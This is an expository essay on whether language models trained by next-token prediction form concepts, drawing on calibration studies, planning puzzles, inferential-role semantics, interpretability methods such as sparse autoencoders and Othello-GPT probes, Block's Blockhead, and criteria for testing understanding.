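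If a model gives every word its true probability, the total for any group of words will also be right, whether the group is "mom" and "mother" or all words for a parent. No one has to tell the model about these groups. Real models only approximate this, but Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that base models come close on whole answers. They asked each model the same question many times and used another model to group answers with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They treated the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. On four sets of questions, when base models answered in a word or a sentence, this confidence usually matched their accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers with 70% confidence were correct.

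Nakkiran and colleagues attribute this to the loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident in a meaning on questions where it is right only 60% of the time. It could lower its loss by making every wording of that meaning a little less likely. They proved part of this explanation and assumed that pre-training finds improvements this simple. Before it chooses its words, a model making this adjustment needs information about how likely it is to give a Paris-type answer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that token-level training ties a model to exact wording. Confidence no longer matched accuracy in models post-trained with reinforcement learning, or when base models wrote out their reasoning first.

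Making a model distinguish between synonyms also has some value. "Mom" is more likely to appear in a text message than in a court judgment, where "mother" is more usual, so a model that predicts these words well has to take into account how formal the text is as well as who is meant.

### What remains of the complaint

The reply based on true frequencies assumes that the same context appears many times. Most long contexts appear only once, so the training data shows only one next token for each and gives no frequencies. To estimate how often "mom" would follow, a model has to generalise from similar contexts, and the loss doesn't specify which contexts are similar.

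Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, studied this problem in artificial languages. In one of them, each of 800 inputs consisted of an identifying number, a shade of colour and a kind of shape, and had exactly one correct answer, such as RED_CIRCLE. Nothing in the loss made RED_CIRCLE more similar to RED_SQUARE than to BLUE_STAR. Theory predicts that a network trained for long enough on such data will represent inputs with different answers as equally far apart. After 30 passes through the data, however, the largest model represented inputs that shared a colour or a shape as more alike. By 10,000 passes this structure had faded, as the theory predicts. Developers usually train on most of a pre-training corpus only a few times at most, so the early phase is probably more relevant to language models, though an 800-example language is much simpler than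 English.

Next-token prediction also gives no explicit signal that two words mean the same thing. A model has to infer this from how the words are used, which can work. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) reports an experiment with 48 artificial tokens, some of them synonyms, and a model trained on 500,000 examples but no list of synonyms. The distances between the model's embeddings closely matched the differences in how the tokens were used. But words can have similar uses without having the same meaning. "Hot" and "cold" both appear in sentences about soup, weather and bathwater, and a model can learn to distinguish them only from passages in which the difference affects what comes next. Common words appear in many such passages but rare words in few, so an explicit signal could help most with rare words.

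A different objection concerns whether training reaches the best possible predictor at all. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, accept that one can break the probability of any sequence into a product of next-token probabilities, so that in principle a next-token predictor can model anything:

P(r₁, r₂, …) = P(r₁) × P(r₂ | r₁) × …

They are concerned that a model may never learn to plan, because during training it always sees the correct text so far. They also set aside the familiar worry that small errors accumulate as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, the chance of at least one error in 200 tokens is more than 86%, but the model could still have learned a good plan and made the error in carrying it out.

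Bachmann and Nagarajan demonstrated this with a puzzle. Several separate paths lead out from a central point. The prompt lists all their links in random order and names the end of one path, and the model has to write out the path from the centre to that end. This is easy to do by working backwards from the end. But once the model is shown the first correct step during training, it can find every later step by looking up the one link that leads onward. It learns this shortcut, which Bachmann and Nagarajan call the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its trainer. Only the first step still requires planning, and that step alone gives too little information to learn from.

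The models fitted up to 200,000 training examples perfectly. On new puzzles of the same kind, they did no better than picking a path at random, which is right about one time in five when there are five paths. More data wouldn't necessarily help, since the shortcut works on every example. When Bachmann and Nagarajan had the models write the path in reverse, even models trained from scratch could learn the task. On some of the easier puzzles, hiding the correct path during training also worked, because the models then had to predict all of it at once.

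This is a gap in the reply from true frequencies, because a model that planned would have had a lower loss, and training didn't produce one. Zhang and colleagues cite the result in their case for predicting concepts, but it doesn't support rewarding synonyms, because each puzzle has exactly one correct answer and no alternative wordings compete with it. The result is a better argument for training models to predict several tokens ahead. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) found that on a puzzle without the shortcut, next-token training began to produce planning, but training on several tokens at once produced more.

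Later work has also narrowed the objection. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to memorise the links of one very large puzzle instead of reading them in the prompt. After also training on the full paths to some of the ends, the model could write out paths to other ends, whose links it had only seen separately. Its embeddings reflected the distance between points, even points that never appeared together in training. The original failure therefore concerns planning over information in the prompt, and may not extend to information stored in the weights, where pre-training puts most of a model's knowledge.

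### The 2023 sketch of concept-aware pre-training

Shani and colleagues proposed building concepts into pre-training, so that a model would select a concept before a word. Their example is the sentence "At the party we had cake and ice cream."

1. Pick a phrase that has a Wikipedia article, here "ice cream", and mask it.
2. Collect the Wikipedia categories that the article belongs to, along with their parent categories. Drop those that are too narrow, such as "Independence Day (US) foods", or too broad, such as "World cuisine".
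3. Make copies of the sentence with different combinations of the remaining categories inserted before the gap. One copy would read "At the party we had cake and <Dairy food, Frozen desserts>", followed by the gap.
4. Measure the model's loss on "ice cream" in each copy, and keep only the copies in which it is lower than in the original sentence.
5. Put "ice cream" back into those copies and train a model on them.

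The model would learn to write a category where one helps, and then use it to predict the next words. The idea came partly from Toolformer, a method that adds outside information to training text only where it improves prediction.

Shani and colleagues sketched this method but did not run it, because it would have taken significant resources. The method is a milder change than their criticism suggests, since its last step can use ordinary next-token prediction on text with added labels. One weakness of the test in step 4 is that the categories come from the article on the missing phrase, so they hint at the answer, and the narrowest ones would often lower the loss most. In use, the model would have to predict the category without seeing the answer, which might be nearly as hard as predicting the word. Wikipedia also probably has no category that joins "blizzard" to "slippery roads" as reasons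 for missing a holiday.

Instead, they tested a method that required no training. They took the words that BERT suggested for a gap, grouped them by the similarity of their embeddings in that sentence, and ranked the groups. In 100 test sentences, human raters gave the words in the top group an average score of 95%, against 84% for BERT's top single word. The method also paraphrased each sentence and discarded words that came up in few of the paraphrases, so the grouping may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the groups came from BERT's own embeddings, so training on exact words had already given it some information about which words belong together.

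## The view that prediction can produce concepts

Researchers who hold this view think critics infer too much from the training objective, which doesn't determine how a model arrives at its prediction. A model might match word sequences against stored counts, or it might represent what the text is about. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that models do some of both, and that one has to look inside a model to find out which it does on a given task.

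### Why prediction might lead to concepts

The crudest way to predict text is to count how often each word follows the previous few words, as an n-gram model does. For example, it might count how often "dog" and "cat" follow "The best pet is a". But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 125 trillion possible three-token sequences, about 40 times the number of tokens in Dolma. Most longer passages are new, so a table of counts contains nothing about them.

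A model can predict text better if it represents what different passages have in common. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a text might call "San Francisco's most famous landmark" or describe as an orange bridge across a strait in California, in any of hundreds of languages. The same facts about the bridge help to predict what follows each description. A model that stored these facts separately for every description would need many more weights and could not apply the facts to a new description. If it connects all the descriptions to one internal representation, it has to store the facts only once. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so one would expect it to produce such representations.

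By the same reasoning, a model will learn only the distinctions that help it predict. Distinguishing the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps because different words follow mentions of each, but learning a difference that never affects the next token would not improve its predictions. The argument also shows that concepts would be useful, but not that training will find them. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzles, training failed to find a solution with a lower loss, and it might miss concepts too.

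The arithmetic of the last step shows how prediction can at least group words. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, studied the readout, the table of weights that turns a model's final internal state into a score for every token. If h is the list of numbers that the model has computed for the context, and w is the token's row in the table, then

score = h · w

which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. Training raises or lowers a token's score partly by moving its row, toward h if the token comes next and away from h if it doesn't. Because "mom" and "mother" come next in similar contexts, their rows drift in similar directions over a whole corpus.

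He and colleagues observed the result in Pythia, a family of open base models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Between about 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pre-training, the readout reorganised, and simple classifiers began to identify a token's broad category, such as nouns for animals, from its row. Nobody had given the models these categories. Still, a group of words with similar uses is much less than a concept, which also has to support inferences.

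### Concepts as roles

In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply to language models the theory that concepts are inferential roles. They wrote partly in reply to the octopus argument, which they think assumes that reference determines meaning. They object that words like "justice" have meaning but no object to point to, and that people can think about things that don't exist, such as an aphid-sized accordion, or that couldn't exist, such as a perpetual motion machine.

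They think reference explains little about even many ordinary concepts. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or make them too small to see, or bigger than a house for very large packages. Nobody has considered all the things that could be postage stamps, so knowing the concept can't consist of knowing a list of them. Roughly, a stamp is something that one pays for and attaches to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letter and delivery, and changes with them. When credit cards became a new form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them. On this account, knowing how a concept relates to others also lets people recognise instances of it.

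Piantadosi and Hill borrow another example from Block, the equation f = m · a. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people know very little about what force and mass ultimately are, yet their thoughts about the equation still have meaning.

If concepts get their content from such relations, a learner could acquire them from text. People used their concepts to write the text, and Piantadosi and Hill argue that a learner may be able to infer those concepts from it, as one can build a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement. They also cite Packard and colleagues (1980), who showed that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system with many dimensions from a record of a single quantity over time. The analogy doesn't establish that text records enough about human thought, but it does make it risky to judge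 by intuition what a learner could recover from text.

A closer parallel is AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its training data contained no zinc ions, but it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where a zinc ion would sit. To predict the shapes well, it had to learn something about a cause that was missing from its data.

Piantadosi and Hill don't think that language models have complete human concepts. They treat reference as one part of a concept's role, and think it matters for some concepts but not others. People had a concept of water long before they knew it was H₂O, and the discovery enriched that concept. Similarly, the octopus lacks the part of the concept COCONUT that covers how coconuts look, but it may have other parts. If so, a camera would add to a concept the octopus already had.

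Much of their evidence concerned similarity. Grand and colleagues (2022), for example, found that word embeddings contain scales from small to big and from safe to dangerous that roughly match human ratings. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that the theory traditionally also requires sensitivity to inferences and to the ways concepts combine. A model could place "vixen" close to "fox" and still not infer that a vixen is female. Piantadosi and Hill set a similar standard themselves when they write that a symbol means AND only if it combines with TRUE and FALSE in the right way.

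Hattiangadi and Schoubye reject the whole approach, even for logical words, which the theory fits best. "And" doesn't refer to anything, and many of the theory's defenders hold that the rules for using it in arguments determine what it means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye maintain that "and" is still meaningless when a language model produces it. This claim is again about outputs, so it leaves open whether the model has an internal state that plays the role of AND in its processing.

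Piantadosi and Hill conclude that researchers cannot work out which concepts a model has from its architecture, training data or objective, and must instead study how its internal states relate to each other. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Pavlick (2023) takes a similar position on grounding and would settle the matter by studying models' representations rather than through thought experiments alone.

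### Three kinds of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz organise the results of such studies. Most come from mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. Philosophers commonly describe understanding as a grasp of how things are connected, and Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding by what a model connects. Each kind builds on the one above it in the table.

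| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different descriptions of one thing or property | A feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activity |
| State-of-the-world | Things and the facts about them, including facts that change | Links between features, and internal records that the model updates |
| Principled | Many facts that follow from one rule | A compact circuit that works out the answers instead of storing them |

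Two types of layer perform most of the computation in the first two rows. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. The word "bridge" alone might activate only a general feature for bridges, but if "Golden Gate" came just before it, an attention layer can copy that information to the position of "bridge". The multi-layer perceptrons that follow combine this information into a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and add associated information from their weights. In the simplest case, one large weight connects the feature for the bridge to a feature for being in San Francisco.

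Links that belong to a concept, such as the link from CAT to MAMMAL, count as conceptual understanding. The link between Marie Curie and physics is a fact about the world, so it belongs in the second row. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that philosophers dispute how sharp the line between the two is. The evidence for the third row includes grokking, in which a network that seemed only to be memorising its training examples suddenly begins to get new ones right.

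The links between features come close to what the inferential theory requires. If a model's feature for cats reliably activates its feature for mammals, and this affects what the model writes, the model has something like a readiness to infer that a cat is a mammal. This argument depends on whether features are real and whether they represent what researchers think they represent.

### How researchers find features

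At any layer, a token's list of numbers defines a point in a space with one dimension for each number. According to the linear representation hypothesis, the model represents a property or a thing as a direction in this space. A description of the Matterhorn might put the point far along the directions for tallness, peaks and the Matterhorn itself.

A single neuron, which is one position in the list, often responds to several unrelated things, so a feature does not always have its own neuron. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

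The usual explanation is superposition, which means that a model represents more features than it has neurons. Some of the directions that represent these features then can't be quite at right angles, so the features interfere with each other. If two directions are 85 degrees apart, a strength of 10 along one shows up as a strength of about 0.87 along the other. This interference is tolerable because only a few features matter in any one passage. For example, a text about the Eiffel Tower rarely involves quantum physics. The number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so there is room for many features.

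Researchers try to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second neural network that learns to rebuild the first model's internal activity, x, out of a long list of directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂ and so on are the directions, f₁, f₂ and so on are the strengths of the features in this passage, and b is a constant. Training reduces the error in rebuilding x, but also penalises the autoencoder for using many features at once. Without that penalty it could copy x, because it has many more directions than there are neurons. Researchers then look at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and name the feature after what the passages share. The name is an interpretation that they have to test.

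### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues (2024), at Anthropic, used this method to find millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that seemed to represent the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use Templeton's team's tests of this feature to explain what it takes to show that a model has a concept.

Templeton and colleagues tested the feature for sensitivity. It became active in response to many references to the bridge, including "the colored bridge in SF", in several languages and in pictures. A feature for bridges in general, or for famous landmarks, would also have passed this test, so they tested for specificity too. The feature's strongest activations occurred only when the Golden Gate Bridge was present, although similar bridges and other San Francisco sights could activate it weakly.

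A sceptic can accept both results and still say that the feature only correlates with the bridge. Texts that mention the bridge differ from other texts, and any system that predicts them well will contain something that varies with those differences. To be a representation, the feature also has to play a part in what the model does.

Templeton and colleagues tested this by steering, which means changing the strength of a feature while the model runs. They fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude usually said it had none, but with this change it replied, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge." It also kept bringing conversations on other topics back to the bridge.

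Beckmann and Queloz conclude that the model actively uses the feature to produce its output. The result shows that later layers treat this direction as information about the Golden Gate Bridge in particular, because increasing it made Claude talk about that bridge rather than produce nonsense. But Williams requires that a model's ordinary success depend on the representation, and ten times the maximum is far outside normal conditions. Removing the feature and seeing whether Claude could still answer questions about the bridge would test this requirement more directly.

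Another objection is that a direction only responds to certain inputs, so it cannot be misapplied as a concept can. Someone who sees a different red bridge through fog and takes it for the Golden Gate, for example, has made a mistake. Beckmann and Queloz give two answers. Some philosophers require only that other people can judge a use to be correct or incorrect, and people routinely judge models' words this way. Others hold that a state can be wrong if it has the function of representing something, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training may provide that function.

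Some features respond to inputs that share very little wording. Templeton and colleagues interpreted one feature as transit infrastructure, and it responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and wormholes. Tarng and colleagues (2025) found an eye feature that responded to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in ":)" and to lines of code that draw eyes. A stored link between two strings couldn't explain this range, though a large collection of such links might explain some of it.

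These features are weaker evidence about pre-training, because Claude 3 Sonnet is a finished assistant that can also process images. Beckmann and Queloz attribute the features to next-token prediction, which seems likely, since most of the text about bridges in a model's training data comes from pre-training.

### A board game learned from lists of moves

Othello-GPT offers a cleaner test because Li and colleagues (2023) trained it only to predict the next token. They gave the small model lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can change many squares, so who played on a square doesn't determine whose disc is there now.

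The model nearly always produced legal moves, even in games with an opening that Li and colleagues had left out of the training data. That opening accounts for a quarter of all possible games. Li and colleagues then used probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal activity. Probes that used a simple direction for "black" or "white" did badly, but more complicated probes could identify the state of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

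The results from the complicated probes were inconclusive, because a powerful enough classifier can find patterns that the model itself doesn't use. Beckmann and Queloz compare this with jet streams in a climate simulation. An expert could find jet streams in the program's output even if the program had no variable for them, but nobody would say that the program understands jet streams.

Nanda and colleagues (2023) answered much of this doubt. They looked for "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" and "white", and found that simple linear probes could read the whole board almost perfectly. Both teams also changed the model's internal record of a square, and the model then produced moves that were legal only on the changed board. This is better evidence of use than the steered conversations with Claude, because the effect of each change followed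 from the rules of Othello and the model's success at producing legal moves depended on the record being right.

The same model also used shortcuts, and seemed to rely less on its record of the board toward the end of a game. Nanda and colleagues suggested that simpler rules take less computation when only a few squares are left. Beckmann and Queloz think larger models also mix methods, reproducing memorised passages and following word statistics in some places while using concepts in others. If so, a model that makes a crude mistake may still have the relevant concept, and researchers who find a concept inside a model can't assume the model will use it every time.

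Othello has 64 squares, fixed rules and no hidden information, so it is much simpler than the world that ordinary text describes. Still, the Othello experiment refutes the claim that next-token prediction can never lead a model to represent the situation behind a sequence of symbols.

### How features form during pre-training

For ordinary text, the most direct evidence comes from base models at different stages of pre-training. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, studied two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. They selected 32 of the 154 saved copies, from the untrained network to the end of training at step 143,000, including every copy before step 10,000.

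One could train a separate autoencoder on each copy, but then it would be hard to tell which feature in one corresponds to which feature in the next. Ge and colleagues used a crosscoder instead, which rebuilds the activity of all the copies together. For copy t it has

xᵗ ≈ bᵗ + f₁d₁ᵗ + f₂d₂ᵗ + f₃d₃ᵗ + …

The strengths f₁, f₂ and so on are the same for every copy, but the directions can differ. If a feature doesn't exist yet in a copy, the penalty for using features shrinks its direction there toward zero length. The length of d₁ᵗ therefore measures how strongly the first feature is present in copy t, and one can track it through training.

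Some features were already present in the untrained network, but they mostly responded to particular tokens and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, 0.7% of the way through pre-training. At about the same point, most features abruptly changed direction by almost 90 degrees. After that they turned slowly, and most lasted for over 60% of the copies.

Ge and colleagues also examined what the models learned before step 1,000, when the loss fell fastest. The models' predictions quickly came to match the frequencies of single tokens and pairs of tokens, and the loss approached the lowest value achievable from those frequencies alone. Ge and colleagues call this period the statistical learning phase and the rest of pre-training the feature learning phase. The idea that a language model knows only which words tend to go together therefore describes Pythia quite well,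 but only for about the first hundredth of its pre-training.

More complex features tended to form later. Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that depend on more of the context, including some that help continue a phrase seen earlier in the text, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and the step at which a feature was strongest was 0.309. This correlation is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ratings account for only about a tenth of the variation.

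Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the smaller model's answers. They multiplied the feature's strength by the rate at which the answer would change with it, and calculated that rate at several strengths to refine the estimate. One task was to choose the right verb after phrases like "The teachers near the desk". Features for plural nouns came first, followed by features that mark where a phrase like "near the desk" ends, and different features contributed most at different stages. Ge and colleagues checked the estimates by removing features. Across the tasks they tried, removing a few dozen of the most important ones disrupted the model's performance, and keeping only a few dozen was enough to restore it.

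This is good evidence that next-token prediction by itself produces internal categories that a model uses. But the tasks mainly tested grammar and the copying of patterns. PLURAL NOUN resembles a concept in that it applies to new cases, but a model needs much less to have it than to have BIRD or HAIKU. Ge and colleagues also found a feature that seemed to represent magazines, but their tests of performance didn't involve concepts of that kind.

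*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports a similar development in Pythia. Early in training, the model had features for particular tokens, such as one for the word ending "-ans". Later features covered whole groups, such as nouns derived from verbs. This shift continued after the model's accuracy had stopped improving, so a test of accuracy alone would not have detected the later changes.

Outputs can also mislead for another reason, which He and colleagues found. A thousand steps into pre-training, a Pythia model with a billion weights continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the team kept the model's internal state the same but used the readout from the end of training, it preferred "are". The state already encoded that the subject was plural, but the early readout couldn't yet express it. The team then pre-trained several tiny models that differed in how fast the readout learned.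 With a faster readout, this gap closed sooner and the final loss hardly changed. So an early copy of a model that fails a test may already have the relevant category. This problem affects Ge and colleagues' dates less, because those dates come from activity in the middle of the model.

### How far to trust these methods

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, so parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

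The features that Ge and colleagues found in the untrained Pythia models are a mild example. An untrained network gives every token a different list of numbers, so an autoencoder can find a direction for a particular token in it. A feature is therefore evidence of learning only if the untrained network lacks it, which is true of most of the features that formed after step 1,000. Méloux and colleagues recommend treating every explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against specific alternatives. For the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one alternative would be a set of narrower features that respond to different phrases.

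Researchers disagree about whether autoencoders find the features that a model really uses. Beckmann and Queloz mention that some features don't carry over to new data, and that people misinterpret others when they read the examples. An autoencoder may also split one concept into several features, and a general feature for animals may not activate on lions if a narrower feature covers them. The number of features that an autoencoder finds is therefore not a count of the concepts in a model.

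Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, questions whether autoencoders are needed. Many researchers were convinced of superposition by an image model whose tangled neurons Cammarata attributes to flaws in the model's design and to weak tools. In models of the same size with newer designs, trained on the same data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata calls this explanation a working hypothesis and extends it to large language models. If it is right, the usual account of how models store features is wrong, but that would not count against the view that they form concepts, since researchers could then find concepts in the neurons themselves.

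Finding a feature is also much easier than explaining a whole model. In *AlgZoo*, Hilton (2026) describes a collection of models studied at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. The largest one that the researchers more or less fully understand has 32 weights. They put substantial effort into one with 432 weights and failed to understand it as fully. The smaller of Ge and colleagues' two models has 160 million. No one can yet list everything that contributes to such a model's answer, so even when the model has the right feature for a task, it is hard to rule out that it relies mostly on shortcuts.

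Some leading interpretability teams no longer treat explaining whole models as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced this change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to break models down into interpretable components. That team now prioritizes research that could help with safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. These changes make a complete account of how a large model uses its concepts less likely to come soon, but they don't imply that the features found so far are illusory.

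One newer method turns a model's internal activity directly into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe another's internal activity, and a third copy to rebuild the activity from the description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward true descriptions, so a description could allow accurate rebuilding and still mislead a reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main examples with other methods. Lindsey considers tools of this kind promising but not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard against misbehaviour. A description that mentions a bridge would need the same tests of specificity and causal role as a feature from a sparse autoencoder.

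## What would separate understanding from memorised association

No one can yet fully explain what happens inside a large language model, so most evidence about its concepts comes from its answers. A thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows why answers alone, however good, can't settle whether a system understands anything.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine, which philosophers call Blockhead, that could pass an hour-long Turing test. A person can type only a finite number of different texts in an hour. Suppose a very large team of programmers lists every such text that reads as a conversation in which one side always replies sensibly. Each time the judge types a line, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with everything typed so far, and types the next line from it. The machine would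 have a sensible reply to anything, but Block holds that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because its programmers thought of every reply.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. In another of his examples, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Jones's games are brilliant but are no evidence that he can play chess. Block claims only that some kinds of processing, such as looking up whole conversations, don't amount to intelligence. He doesn't infer that intelligent systems must work as people do. If we met Martians who behaved just like us, and then found that they processed information very differently, he thinks it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

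Nobody could build a machine that stores every possible conversation. Block discusses a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so a test of 100 sentences would allow 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations, more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition of intelligence. That reply works against a definition, but researchers testing a real model need to rule out only the explanations that could be true of it.

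Block also mentions a more feasible hybrid that combines a much smaller list with tricks like those of a 1960s chatbot, which picked out words such as "father" and asked about them. Sceptics think of language models in a similar way, as systems that store a lot of text and fill the gaps with shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz say this view treats language models as real-world approximations of Blockhead. Most AI tests still judge systems only by their answers. In *Beyond Behavior*, Konigsberg (2026) traces this habit to Turing and argues that it has constrained the field for seven decades.

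### Six criteria

A good test rules out a particular rival explanation. To check whether the horse Clever Hans was only reading people's faces, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst hid their faces from him, and also had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Hans failed both times. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, recommends the same approach for AI and gives an example of how easy it is to miss a rival explanation. In a 2007 experiment, infants watched one puppet push a climber up a hill and another push it down, and nearly all then reached for the helper. Five years later, a different team noticed that the climber had bounced only in the helpful scenes. When it bounced in both kinds of scene, the infants showed no preference.

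Researchers have proposed several criteria for telling concepts from memorised associations in language models.

| A system with the concept should | Rival explanation | How the result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Answer equally well when the wording changes | It recognises familiar strings | The new version may be harder for an unrelated reason |
| Use the concept as well as define it | It has memorised the definition | The task may need another skill, such as counting syllables |
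| Agree with its own examples when it judges them | It produces and judges examples by unconnected habits | A system can be consistently wrong |
| Succeed on cases absent from its training data | It has stored the answers | A shortcut may also work on new cases |
| Learn new tasks in the way the concept implies | It has a separate trick for each task | Several rules may fit the new examples |
| Have an internal representation that causes the behaviour | It uses a lookup table or a shortcut | Changing the representation may disrupt other processing too |

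*The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) describes how changing a test exposed a shortcut used by the language model BERT. One item argued that felons should be allowed to vote, since someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. BERT had to choose whether "Grand theft auto is a felony" or "Grand theft auto is not a felony" fitted this argument. It did nearly as well as people on such items. Then researchers noticed that words like "not" helped to predict the right answer. When they changed the items to remove this clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

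Changing a test can also make it unfair. In one kind of letter puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to make the same change to "pqrs". GPT-3 did about as well as people on these puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell then changed the order of some letters in the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the GPT models tested did much worse. The original researchers replied that the new puzzles required counting positions in the alphabet, which those models did badly without a programming tool. Millière and Rathkopf (*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, 2024) think this could explain the difference, so the result doesn't show that the models couldn't reason by analogy.

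A student who can define a haiku but not recognise one fails the criterion of use. Mancoridis and colleagues call such errors potemkins when a model makes them. It is easier to test whether a model's judgements agree with what it produces, because the tester doesn't need to know the right answer. The tester asks the model to write a haiku, then asks it whether the result is a haiku. Disagreement suggests that the model didn't use the same rule for both tasks. Agreement is weaker evidence of understanding, because the model could use the same wrong rule for both, such as requiring lines of five, eight and five syllables.

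Cases absent from the training data are hard to find. Even if a question is new, a model may piece together an answer from similar ones. Mitchell, following the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, calls this approximate retrieval. Researchers can avoid the problem by training a small model themselves and leaving some cases out of its training data, as Li and colleagues did with an Othello opening.

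Success on new cases can still rest on the wrong rule. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, tested three reasoning models on 480 puzzles about simple concepts such as "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows grids of coloured cells before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, and had to state their rule as well as produce the new grid. OpenAI's o3 got 76% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people. But about 27% of its correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or missed the intended concept, against about 7% for people. (The human figure is uncertain, because the team couldn't classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids.)

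In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 listed the numbers that appeared least often and took the second smallest, which happened to give the right colour. Its rule fitted all the examples but had nothing to do with being in the middle, so it would fail on other puzzles about that concept.

The learning criterion concerns how a model extends what it knows to a new task, which the inductive bias probe tests directly. The causal criterion requires researchers to change something inside the model, as in the steering experiments on Claude.

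### Fodor's criteria as unit tests

Programmers use unit tests to check that each part of a program does what it should. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned parts of Jerry Fodor's theory of concepts into tests of this kind. According to Fodor, concepts apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts and cause thoughts and behaviour. The tests used artificial images with 18 made-up names, each of which stood for a combination of a layout, a shape and a kind of edge. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. Lovering and Pavlick tested five vision networks on four requirements:

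- **Grounded:** The name should depend on the right parts of the image. The networks named about 98% of the images correctly, including sets that differed only in layout, shape or edge.
- **Reusable:** A single detector for "vertical" should work whatever the shape. Detectors that had seen each property in only one combination were right about 75% of the time on new combinations, and did better after more varied training.
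- **Modular:** Removing the layout from a network's internal representation should leave the shape and edge intact. It largely did.
- **Causal:** After this removal, a network should confuse a dax with a "slup", which differs only in layout, but not with a "blick", which differs in shape. All five networks failed, because they could still tell the layouts apart far more often than chance.

The causal failure has at least two explanations. The removal method deleted only the most prominent direction for each property, so the networks may have used information that it missed. Deleting more directions damaged everything. Alternatively, the networks may have represented a dax both as a combination of parts and as a single whole, and used only the whole to choose the name. Lovering and Pavlick looked in earlier layers for signs that the parts produced the whole. The overall error rates were close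 to those expected if they did, but the errors occurred on different images than expected, and the question stayed open.

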